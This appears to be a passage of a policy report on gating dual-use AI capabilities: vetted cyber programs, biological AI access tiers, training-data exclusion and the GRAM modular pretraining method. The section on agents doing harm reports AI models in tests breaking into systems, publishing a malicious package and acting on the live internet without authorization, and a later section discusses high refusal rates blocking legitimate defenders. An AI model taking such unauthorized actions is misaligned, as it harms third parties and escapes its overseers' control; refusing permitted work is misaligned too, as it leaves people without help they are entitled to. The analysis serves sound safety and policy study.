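An attacker who takes over an approved account inherits its permissions. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic began locking users out of their accounts because malware had copied their login sessions. The browser stores a small file, called a session cookie, that keeps a user signed in. A thief who copies it can skip the login, including any second factor. Anthropic ended the stolen sessions, removed saved payment methods and refunded unauthorized charges. The report covers Claude accounts in general and does not mention any in the vetted program.

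The incident shows a limit of the login rules. A physical security key prevents a thief from signing in with a stolen password, but it does not by itself protect a session that is already open, so the security of the user's computer matters more. One victim traced the infection to a pirated game, which is less likely to be installed on a computer that an employer controls. Anthropic requires such computers for Red Team Access but not for Defense Access, the only tier open to individuals. This is a reasonable compromise if Defense Access does withhold the more dangerous work, since the requirement would exclude most independent researchers.

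Stolen API keys, which let software use an account, are easier to deal with. The criminals in Anthropic's September misuse report used one victim's key for about three weeks. Under the seven-day rule, that key would have expired within a week, and they would have had to steal its replacement to keep their access. From December 15, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys even for Defense Access, and it recommends a system that issues short-lived credentials. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests only from approved network addresses, so a stolen key should not work from anywhere else.

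Some of these protections depend on the customer's honesty, because companies attest to their own background checks and device rules, and a careless company could attest to controls it does not enforce. Anthropic's software can enforce others, such as the ban on API keys, by keeping a workspace inactive until it meets the conditions.

### Insiders and monitoring

An approved employee can misuse the model without stealing anything. Background checks may screen out some people, and the limits of 75 and 25 users reduce the number of people a company has to trust. Beyond that, detecting misuse depends mostly on someone reviewing the account's activity.

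Anthropic therefore stores data from everyone in the program by default and expects people to be able to review automated warnings. Amazon's Bedrock platform does not yet support such reviews, so most customers there cannot join. But organizations that already have an exemption from data retention can use the program for internal work without Anthropic keeping their data, even on Bedrock. A bank or government office with secrets to protect may need an exemption, but it leaves investigators with less material if an employee is malicious.

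Anthropic is working on a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026), it combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Eligible organizations will be able to store the data in cloud systems they control. This protects customers' secrets better than central storage, but investigators may then need cooperation from the suspect's employer.

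The company can also withdraw access after granting it. According to the Office of Rep. Liccardo, US officials became concerned in 2026 about a South Korean telecommunications company that had access to Mythos, and considered export controls. Anthropic revoked the company's access, and the officials did not impose the controls at that time.

### Products built on restricted models

A vetted company could also pass its access to unvetted people, for example by selling a chatbot that forwards customers' questions to Mythos. OpenAI forbids approved users to resell their access or build it into products for customers, and directs companies that want to do either to a separate partner program. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the companies OpenAI allows to use the models in security products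 and services.

Anthropic bases its rules on how much control the customer has over the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can steer the model. The risk is much lower if the user can receive only a particular kind of output, such as a patch. Anthropic accepts applications for defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet approve products that let customers write their own prompts.

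Anthropic's Claude Security product works this way. A business customer selects some of its code, Mythos scans it, and the customer gets a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. The customer can't then ask Mythos to write an exploit, because the product has no place to type the request. This makes the restriction more reliable than a classifier meant to detect bad intentions. However, a list of unpatched flaws is also useful to an attacker, so the arrangement depends on customers scanning only their own code.

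### When an approved user's agent does harm

Vetting checks the person, but a model working as an agent can cause harm that the person did not intend. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into systems during security tests. The testers had deliberately turned off the cyber safeguards, and an error in an outside company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. One model reached a production database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*).

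Five days later, the UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its tests. In this case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

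These were evaluations rather than customers' projects, but an approved red team also runs a powerful model with fewer safeguards. The testers were legitimate, so checking their identities more carefully would not have helped. Restricting the agent itself could help. Anthropic requires controls on outbound connections for its two upper tiers. OpenAI strongly encourages Daybreak customers to use a mode that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them, and recommends isolated environments. These recommendations are weaker than requirements, especially for users who joined the program because safeguards were slowing them down.

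### Defenders who are refused or left out

The most common complaint is that safeguards block legitimate work. Axios reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI heard from security researchers who kept getting refusals even from GPT-5.5-Cyber, and responded by pointing to the rise from 57.3% to 95.0%. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) defends blocking most cyber work on the public models as a way to limit misuse, and says the company is trying to reduce false alarms for programmers who want to write secure code. It warns approved users that some of their legitimate requests may still be refused.

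Approval can be quick for people who qualify. In an account on AppSec Santa, an applicant was blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon, under the program's earlier rules. One satisfied applicant's experience is weak evidence of the average wait, and the current target times are longer.

OpenAI and Anthropic reserve their offensive tiers for organizations, so a freelance penetration tester can get only Defense Access or Daybreak Blue. If the freelancer forms a company, Anthropic's route for small firms still requires two certified testers. A large company can supply the documents more easily, whether or not its staff are more trustworthy. The rule has some justification, because an organization can supervise its employees and has more to lose, but it excludes skilled people for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

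Anthropic's main reply is to offer help that doesn't require direct access to the model. In August, it announced a fund with $35 million in credits for open-source security. In October, it introduced free security scans for open-source projects, along with engineering support and threat research for operators of critical infrastructure. OpenAI gives selected open-source maintainers credits and conditional access to its own scanning tool. This helps volunteers who want to find and fix flaws in a project, but does little for freelance testers, whose job is to attack systems for clients.

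The value of the exclusions depends on how much misuse they prevent. Neither OpenAI's August announcement nor Anthropic's program rules estimate this, or report how many applicants the companies rejected or how many approved accounts they later closed. Without such figures, it is hard to tell whether a stricter rule stops criminals or mainly turns away honest people with incomplete paperwork.

Governments can also shut out defenders whom a company has approved. When the June order led Anthropic to disable Fable and Mythos for everyone, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders asked the administration to lift the order. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), they argued that Mythos was good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that taking it away could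 help America's adversaries. Anthropic still reviews every application for Specialized Access, the highest tier, with US officials. The officials may have intelligence that a company lacks, but their involvement also means that a red team at a power company abroad needs US government approval.

Another complaint concerns defenders outside the programs, who may need to know what members have found. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, objected to contract terms that could stop participants from sharing serious vulnerabilities and misuse risks with others. His office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* credits Anthropic with responding and includes his call for OpenAI to let members of Trusted Access for Cyber share such information responsibly, including with the Department of Homeland Security and intelligence agencies.

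## Restricted access to biological AI, and the limit set by open weights

Like penetration testers, biologists need answers to many questions that an attacker would also ask. They use two kinds of AI system. A general language model can summarize papers, analyze data and help plan an experiment. A specialized model, or biological AI tool, learns from DNA, protein or other biological data, and predicts what a molecule does or designs a new one. The vaccine designer might ask a language model how to study a viral surface protein and use a specialized model to predict the protein's shape. The leading language models mostly run on their developers' servers, but scientists often publish specialized models for anyone to download, which makes access much harder to control.

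### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a language model for life sciences research, on April 16, 2026. At first only qualified Enterprise customers in the United States could use it. Eligible organizations anywhere have been able to apply for access since September 11, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). This gives researchers an alternative if Fable's biology classifier still sends their virology questions to a weaker model.

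In OpenAI's launch tests, GPT-Rosalind beat the company's general model, GPT-5.4, on six of the eleven tasks in LABBench2, which covers research work such as finding papers and designing protocols. The gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics also helped test it on unpublished RNA sequences. In predicting what the sequences do, the best of ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts, though picking the best of ten probably overstates the model's ability. Because GPT-5.4 did at least as well on the other five LABBench2 tasks, restricting GPT-Rosalind withholds only part of the capability, and OpenAI still needs biology safeguards on the models it sells to everyone.

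OpenAI approves organizations and university labs, not individuals. During the trial period, OpenAI's *Request access* required applicants to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, name someone accountable for safety, have controls against misuse by insiders, and limit access to people with a defined need. The person who submitted the form also had to pass a government ID check.

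As of November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two access tiers, Discovery and Research. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, interpreting protocols and planning experiments, and uses an older model with stricter monitoring. Research covers "frontier biological work" and includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organization in Discovery needs another review to move to Research. Labs at US universities without an Enterprise agreement can apply through a separate academic plan, which excludes API access. Organizations with API access can use it to build internal tools but not products for customers.

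Inside an approved company, the administrator decides who can use GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI tells administrators of Enterprise accounts to keep the model off by default and turn it on for a particular role. However, a person whose main role excludes the model can still get access through a second role that includes it. An administrator who forgets this could give access to more people than intended.

The vaccine designer's access would therefore depend on her employer. Wybitul would match her biosafety certificate to the category of each answer, whereas OpenAI reviews an organization's research and intended use, then relies on the organization to choose its users. OpenAI thus learns more about the purpose of the work than it would from a certificate, but less about each person.

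OpenAI also sponsors defensive work through its *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, which offers free API use to academic, nonprofit and government-affiliated teams and to small and midsized companies. Participants might model epidemics, detect outbreaks early or develop treatments. Applicants describe their project, budget, security controls and plans for handling biological risks. The program is open worldwide, and OpenAI has separately extended access to GPT-Rosalind to selected US and allied government bodies with public health or biodefense missions.

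OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which works on vaccines against epidemic threats, among the program's early partners. The program gives priority to projects with a clear plan for sharing their results. That suits an outbreak forecast but fits less easily with research on new biological threats, where the results may be as sensitive as the model.

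### Matching access to the risk of a tool

Many biological AI tools pose little danger, so strict rules for all of them would mostly burden harmless research. Carter and Butchello (2026) therefore propose four risk levels in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. They developed the framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, after interviewing tool developers and biosecurity experts.

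A developer finds their tool's type in a list of eight, such as protein engineering or vaccine design, and considers how someone might misuse a tool of that type. The developer then considers what raises the risk. The risk is higher if the tool learned from new experimental data that others lack, can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms. Ideally, experts on weapons development and on the people who might attempt it would make a fuller assessment, but Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many developers can't get that help.

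The risk level then determines who may have access to the tool. The rules are looser for API access because the developer keeps the weights and can monitor requests.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2 (low) | Learns from the DNA or proteins of many species, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
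| 3 (medium) | Designs variants of one gene therapy virus | Legitimate users with a reason to have it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Learns from the genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new experiments to validate it | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

The level 3 example is a model that redesigns adeno-associated virus, which gene therapists use to carry genes into cells. A patient who is already immune to the virus may not benefit from the treatment, so the model designs variants that existing immunity does not stop. The same kind of change would be dangerous in a virus that causes serious disease, which is a reason not to put the model at level 1 or 2. But the model was trained only on data from this virus and is unlikely to work on others, so Carter and Butchello don't rate it as high risk.

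To use this model through an API, a gene therapist would need a working email address or phone number and a connection to a relevant institution or group. To download it, she would also have to confirm her identity on a call or with government ID, show that she belongs to the scientific community, and have a reason for using the tool. The license would forbid her to pass it on. If the developers later tested many designs in the lab and trained the model on the results, they might have to raise it to level 4. She would then need to have a specific project before she could download the model, and the reviewer might check her grant or contact someone else at her institution.

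Developers could run these checks themselves or leave them to a platform that hosts many tools. A simple registration page may be enough for level 2, but the higher levels need trained staff, which a university lab with high turnover may struggle to provide. A shared platform would be more consistent but expensive. Carter and Butchello's interviewees also worried that foreign scientists might distrust and avoid a platform run by the US government. Some researchers fear that identifying themselves could expose them to funding cuts or intimidation.

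The reviewers also have to decide who counts as legitimate. Common signs of legitimacy, such as a well-known employer, favor researchers at rich institutions. Several interviewees therefore wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person rather than software to judge each case. CEPI faces the same problem with an AI system it is building for pandemic preparedness, but emphasizes clear, objective criteria set in advance. A workable scheme probably needs fixed criteria to protect applicants from arbitrary decisions, with a way to appeal so that qualified scientists with unusual paperwork aren't shut out.

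Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that filters on a biological tool's inputs and outputs are unreliable because nobody can reliably predict the function of a new biological design. They therefore propose three tiers of checks on customers, modeled on banks' rules against money laundering.

### Restricting the data

Another option is to control sensitive data before anyone trains a model on it. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees described biological AI tools as a condensed form of their training data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, take a similar view and propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4, based on what a model could learn from each type of data.

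Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 covers the sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Levels 2 and 3 cover data on how viruses behave in animals and people. Level 4 covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous.

The controls become stricter with each level. At level 1, a data provider would log downloads and limit their volume. Level 2 would add identity checks and physical security keys. At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure system where they bring their code to the data and take away only results that have passed a check. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records, though not for training large AI models. Scientists could not take away the weights of models trained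 there on the most hazardous data.

Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. A project's lead scientist would classify the data before collecting it, a committee would review the decision within a guaranteed time, and the scientist could appeal. The rules would bind everyone, whereas many earlier US rules on risky biology bind only institutions that take government grants. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a major outbreak, because sharing it quickly can save lives.

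Axios reports in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that more than 100 researchers have endorsed controls of this kind. It also points out that nobody can take back high-risk data once it is on the open web. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this limit and apply their rules only to newly created data.

### Why access control ends at release

None of these checks work on a model that anyone can download. Whoever has the weights can retrain the model and discard the filters around it. Carter and Butchello note that users can also remove safeguards built into the model, such as screening systems and watermarks. The license may forbid misuse, but the developer has no technical way to enforce it.

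Even a restricted download involves some of this risk. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures, through its own servers. *Protein Set Transformer* reports that this version blocks predictions for certain viral proteins. DeepMind can enforce that rule because it controls the servers. It gives the weights only to users with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation, but then has to rely on their good conduct. For riskier tools, Carter and Butchello suggest letting approved users work with the weights on a protected system that prevents copying.

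### Leaving viruses out of Evo 2 and ESM3

Some developers who wanted to publish their models first removed sensitive data from the training set. Evo 2, a model of DNA from the nonprofit Arc Institute, learned from about 9 trillion DNA base pairs from all domains of life, but its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* says they also ensured the model would not give productive answers about the excluded pathogens.

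The company EvolutionaryScale controls access to its protein model, ESM3, by offering it through an API. It has also openly published a smaller version, ESM3-open, but excluded viral sequences and sequences from "select agents" from that version's training data. Select agents are pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates because of their potential danger.

The exclusions had a measurable effect. Bloomfield and colleagues report that removing viral proteins noticeably lowered ESM3's scores on virus-related tests, and that Evo 2 did poorly at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses that infect humans. But these results are for the models before any retraining.

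Some of the same researchers later retrained Evo 2 and found that it became better at predicting features of human viruses, including viruses not in the retraining data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that retraining restored part of the missing ability at low cost. On one test, the retrained model performed nearly as well as one whose developers had not excluded viruses. The model recovered much less ability on viruses only distantly related to those in the retraining data. Even before retraining, the published model contained some relevant information despite the exclusion.

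These findings show that exclusion is a weak barrier for Evo 2, but they don't show that the retrained model is dangerous. Its predictions were still only modestly accurate, and Wei and colleagues do not think anyone could readily use it to cause harm. Filtering held up much better in the language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, so developers of DNA models can't assume that results from language models will apply to theirs. Exclusion, like other forms of deletion, also leaves the vaccine designer with a worse tool.

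The results are also relevant to the proposed data levels. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs closely related data to gain a dangerous ability, particularly laboratory measurements of how viruses behave. They concede that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If future models can learn more from less sensitive data, restricting the laboratory measurements will achieve less, and the levels will need revision.

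### Checking DNA orders instead

Because nobody can recall a published model, some people argue that controls should focus on the physical steps needed to make a pathogen. A design does no harm until someone builds it, and building it may require synthetic DNA, specialized equipment and controlled materials. A company that makes DNA to order can check its customers regardless of whether a design came from an open model, a closed model or a scientific paper.

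Many DNA synthesis companies already check their customers. According to Carter and Butchello, a provider checks a customer's institutional affiliation even when the sequence is harmless. If the sequence resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, the provider looks more closely at the customer and the project, and often asks for documents about the institution and signed approval from its biosafety officer. These checks are stricter than anything Carter and Butchello propose for AI tools, even at level 4. They consider this reasonable because an AI tool supplies only information, while a DNA company supplies physical material.

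This is a good argument for screening DNA orders, but access to models still matters. Screening depends partly on recognizing dangerous sequences, and AI tools can make them harder to recognize. Researchers who tested how well screening detects such sequences, in a study published in *Science*, judged some of their data and tools too risky to publish openly, so Microsoft and IBBIS, a biosecurity organization, arranged tiered access to them. Feldman and colleagues' objection to filters also applies here, because a DNA company can't reliably predict what an unfamiliar sequence will do. As a partial remedy, NTI is working on a standard for recording the intended function of AI-designed sequences so that DNA companies can take it into account, according to its staff profile *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD*.

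Restricting models can help even when DNA screening is good, because it can reduce the number of people who get as far as ordering dangerous DNA. Suppose screening stops 99% of dangerous orders. If ten people each place one, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10%. If a thousand people do, about ten orders get through on average. These figures are invented, and real attempts would not be independent. Screening also can't prevent a language model from helping someone after the DNA arrives, for example by working out why an experiment failed.

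### How much time restricted access buys

Restricting GPT-Rosalind or Mythos is useful until someone publishes a model that can do the same things. The clearest comparison in biology is from August 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's researchers retrained gpt-oss to see how capable a determined attacker could make it, and SecureBio helped test the retrained versions. On average, these versions scored about as well on biology tests as o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. They scored only three to five points higher than the Chinese company DeepSeek's existing open-weight model, which had web access during the test.

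OpenAI had also reduced the amount of biology data in gpt-oss's training. This seems to have made little difference, because the model's biology scores were still about what its general ability would predict. One reassuring interpretation the researchers suggest is that an attacker might not gain much quickly by training the model on more biology data.

That comparison is more than a year old and relied on automated tests, which do not show whether a model could help someone complete a real project. In December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the best closed ones. The gap in biology may be larger or smaller, since developers differ in how much biological training they give their models and how much data they filter out. The delay is also only a rough guide for specialized models, because developers release some of them, including Evo 2, with open weights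 from the start.

*The time window before biological AI spreads* argues for governing biological models during the embargo period, before they become widely available. Evaluators would need to consider both what a model can already do and what it could do after someone trained it on more data. The results for Evo 2 support this advice, because testing only the published model made the exclusion look more effective than it was.

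A few months is a short time to build biological defenses. CEPI aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat, and better screening or early-warning systems can take much longer. Programs such as Rosalind Biodefense let defenders start before comparable open-weight models appear, but defenders will probably have to finish much of the work after attackers have similar tools.

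## Removable modules: the GRAM training method

A developer who filters virus data out of a public model's training data could still serve the vaccine designer better by training a second model on all the data, but each extra model needs its own expensive training run. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) are an attempt to get many such models from a single run. The developer trains one network so that most of what it learns about virology ends up in a small, known part. Approved users get the network with that part switched on, and everyone else gets the network without it.

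Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio, developed the method with researchers at Anthropic. They describe it in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*.

### Choosing which weights learn from an example

When a language model trains on a sentence, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates a gradient for every weight. The gradient is a number showing how a small change in that weight would affect the loss (the error in predicting the next token). Ordinary training uses the gradients to adjust all the weights at once. A sentence about viruses therefore changes the whole network slightly, and afterwards nobody can identify which weights hold its content.

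Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying the gradients by a mask that depends on the training example. (Wybitul was one of the authors.) In its simplest form, the rule is

new weight = old weight − η × mask × gradient,

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. A mask of 1 gives the usual update, and a mask of 0 leaves the weight as it was. For a sentence about viruses, the developer can set the mask to 1 in a chosen region and 0 everywhere else. The whole network still makes the prediction, so the chosen region can build on what the rest knows about English and chemistry.

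In their first demonstration, Cloud and colleagues used a small network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and redraws the pictures from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half. To check the split, they trained another network to redraw every digit from the second half alone. It could redraw 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

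Gradient routing also affects examples that nobody has labeled. When the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single position in a language model's internal representation, words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same position. The researchers call this absorption. Their explanation is that once a region has learned something about a subject, it also helps to predict related text, which leaves less error to correct, so the other weights learn less from that text.

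A test on virology had less clear-cut results. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, including "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons harmed predictions of ordinary web text at least as much as predictions of virology papers, so the researchers had to repair the model with a little more training. They then retrained it on two virology documents to see how much of its virology ability would return. Its loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on virology papers, but only 0.03 higher on web text. The deleted neurons had held some of the model's virology knowledge, along with much that it needed for other text.

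In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) separated the removable knowledge more cleanly by blocking updates at the weights themselves. They also switched off the reserved region while training on some of the text from other subjects, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. They used this method to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. At any given level of performance on other subjects, their model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data, even when the filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method needed about 5% more computing power to reach the same general performance.

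The advantage over filtering probably comes from how the method handles biology in articles not labeled as biology. When a filter misses an article, the whole network learns from it, whereas gradient routing still sends much of that learning to the reserved region. In an experiment with stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved region, the model's Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on about one million Spanish tokens.

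### The difference from a mixture of experts

Many large models already contain separate subnetworks. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) proves that an expert receives gradients only from tokens that pass through it. Experts therefore learn from different data, much as GRAM's modules do.

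In an ordinary mixture of experts, a router learns to choose experts for each token in whatever way lowers the loss. Nothing makes it send all of virology to one expert, so deleting an expert would not reliably remove a subject. GRAM has no learned router. The label on the training data determines which module learns from it, and a large shared core runs on every token.

The shared core is important. The GRAM researchers also tested DEMix, an earlier design that has a separate expert for each subject but no large shared core. It did far worse than the other methods because each expert had to learn basic language on its own, some from very little text.

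### Training and switching off a module

A language model is a stack of layers. Each has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons called an MLP, which processes each token separately and seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. GRAM keeps the usual MLP as the core and adds a small module beside it for each dual-use subject. In the main experiment, each module was a tenth as wide as the core. The output of the combined block is

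h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in).

Here h_in is the list of numbers entering the block, E₁ is the core and E₂ to E₅ are the modules. Each mᵢ is a switch set to 1 or 0, and the core's switch, m₁, is always 1. The block adds the virology module's output to the core's for the vaccine designer, but uses only the core's output for a stranger.

During training, the label on each batch of text determines what runs and what learns:

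| Batch | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core, and sometimes one randomly chosen module | Every part that runs |
| Virology text | The core and the virology module | The virology module always, the core sometimes |

Before training, the developer sets three numbers, called hyperparameters. The first, auxiliary spread, is the probability that the core also learns from a batch of dual-use text. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the simplest case, in which the core stays frozen on such text. In the main experiment, the researchers set auxiliary spread to 0.5, so the core learned from about half of the dual-use batches. Letting the core learn from this text improves the model's general performance and its knowledge of the subject when the module is on, but the model also retains more of that knowledge when the module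 is off.

Core robustness is the probability that a random module is switched on while the model trains on general text. If a module is never on during this training, the core works well alone, but switching one on later worsens predictions on general text. If a module is always on, the core comes to depend on having one. The main experiment used a probability of 0.2. The remaining hyperparameter, the auxiliary factor, sets how often training draws on each dual-use collection. The researchers used a factor of 4 for code and 3 for the other subjects, so the model saw this text more often than its share of the data would imply.

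After training, the developer can switch a module off by setting its mᵢ to 0, or delete its weights from a copy of the model. The model gives the same answers either way, and a user with query access cannot jailbreak it into using a module that isn't running. But someone who steals a complete copy can switch any module back on, so only deletion protects against theft, and only if the stolen copy is one without the module. Neither method protects against an approved user who means harm, because that user has the module switched on.

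### One training run for sixteen profiles

Four modules that can each be on or off give 2⁴ = 16 capability profiles. To produce the same profiles by filtering, a developer would have to train 16 models.

The experiments compared five profiles: the core alone and the core with each of the four modules. Filtering needs a separate model for each profile, so it took five times as much computation as GRAM. The modules add some computation to each training step, so the researchers shortened training slightly to keep GRAM's total no higher than that of one ordinary model. With one module on, the MLP part of the network is about 10% larger. Storing all four modules makes it 40% larger, which still takes much less space than storing several complete models.

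The saving depends on how many profiles the developer wants. One who needs only a public version and an unrestricted version would save at most half the cost. As with filtering, the developer has to decide before training which subjects to separate.

### The compute ratio

The researchers report nearly all their results as compute ratios. They first train a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size that learns from all the data, and record how its loss on each subject falls during training. For any other model, they find the point at which the baseline had the same loss:

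compute ratio = baseline steps needed to reach the same loss ÷ baseline's total steps.

For example, suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps. Its loss on virology papers after s steps is proportional to s^(−0.1) and ends at 2.50. After 6,000 steps, its loss is 2.50 × 0.6^(−0.1), or about 2.63. If a GRAM model with its virology module off also has a loss of 2.63 on these papers, its compute ratio is 6,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.6.

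A ratio of 0.6 on a removed subject therefore means the model predicts text on that subject as well as the baseline did 60% of the way through training. It does not mean the model knows nothing about the subject or has lost 40% of what it knew. In this invented example, its loss is only about 5% higher than the baseline's. Much of a virology paper is ordinary scientific English, so even a model that has never seen one will score well above zero. A removal method can normally do no better than match a filtered model.

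The average can also hide larger changes in the words that matter. In a few sample sentences, switching off a module barely affected the loss on common words but raised it sharply on technical terms such as "fission" and "latency". But the researchers chose those sentences to illustrate the effect, so the examples do not show how consistent it is.

### Children's stories

The first test used two million short stories written by a language model and sorted into 48 topics. Four topics got a module each, and stories on the other 44 topics were used to train the core of a small model with 26 million parameters.

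GRAM matched filtering almost exactly. With all modules off, its compute ratio was 0.61 on stories about deadlines and 0.69 on stories about aliens, compared with 0.64 and 0.69 for a model that had never seen the four topics. In one sample, a boy wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. The model continued the story with a small, glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

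But for stories set in bygone eras, the ratio was 0.90 with either method. These stories probably have so much in common with the others that a model can learn to predict most of them without seeing any. When the researchers added more topics, increasing the number of modules from four to 20, removal became modestly weaker, while performance on kept topics stayed about the same.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

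For a more realistic test, the researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language rare enough to stand in for specialized or proprietary code.

They compared GRAM with filtering and with two cheaper alternatives. The first was model branching, in which a developer trains a base model on filtered data, then trains it further on one dual-use subject at a time. Doing this with full copies leaves the developer with several complete models to run. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids that by freezing the base model and training a small adapter for each subject. If W is a table of weights in the base model, the adapted model uses

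W + BA,

where B and A are two much narrower tables, and only they learn. The developer can attach the virology adapter for approved accounts and leave it off for others, so LoRA provides the same kind of switch as GRAM.

The other alternative was MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains the model to give every possible next token equal probability when the text is about a removed subject.

The researchers then tried to restore the removed subjects by fine-tuning each model on about half a million tokens per subject. The table gives compute ratios from the project page of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, averaged over the five profiles.

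| Method | General text | Kept subjects | Removed subjects | Removed subjects after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Filtered base with LoRA adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

MaxEnt seemed to remove the most until the fine-tuning restored nearly everything. This is suppression, the same weakness that Łucki and colleagues found in RMU. The fine-tuning restored much less with GRAM and LoRA, although it restored somewhat more with GRAM than with filtering.

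Half a million tokens is a small amount of text for an attacker to use, about 1.3% of what the baseline had seen on each subject. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, fully restoring knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens with either their method or strict filtering, and 13 million after RMU. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million in their fine-tuning attacks. The GRAM researchers expect that an attacker with much more text or computing power could recover at least part of a removed subject, as with filtered models. Their test shows that GRAM is much harder to reverse than unlearning, but it doesn't measure how much text or computing power a determined attacker would need.

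### What LoRA does as well, and where GRAM does better

On these results alone, a developer would have little reason to choose GRAM over LoRA. LoRA removed slightly more knowledge and resisted fine-tuning slightly better, and the differences on general text and kept subjects were within the margin of error. LoRA is also a standard technique, and its base model never trains on text labeled as dual-use, whereas GRAM's core learns from some of it. A developer could probably add a LoRA adapter for a new subject without retraining the base model.

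In a smaller experiment, the researchers used LoRA adapters as GRAM's modules and small MLPs as the add-ons to a filtered base. The results depended on the training procedure, not on the kind of module. The main difference between the methods is therefore that GRAM mixes in dual-use text from the start, while LoRA adds it at the end. The researchers acknowledge that their setting favors LoRA, because each subject had little text and the models saw most of the data only once. Small adapters may lack the capacity to learn from much larger collections.

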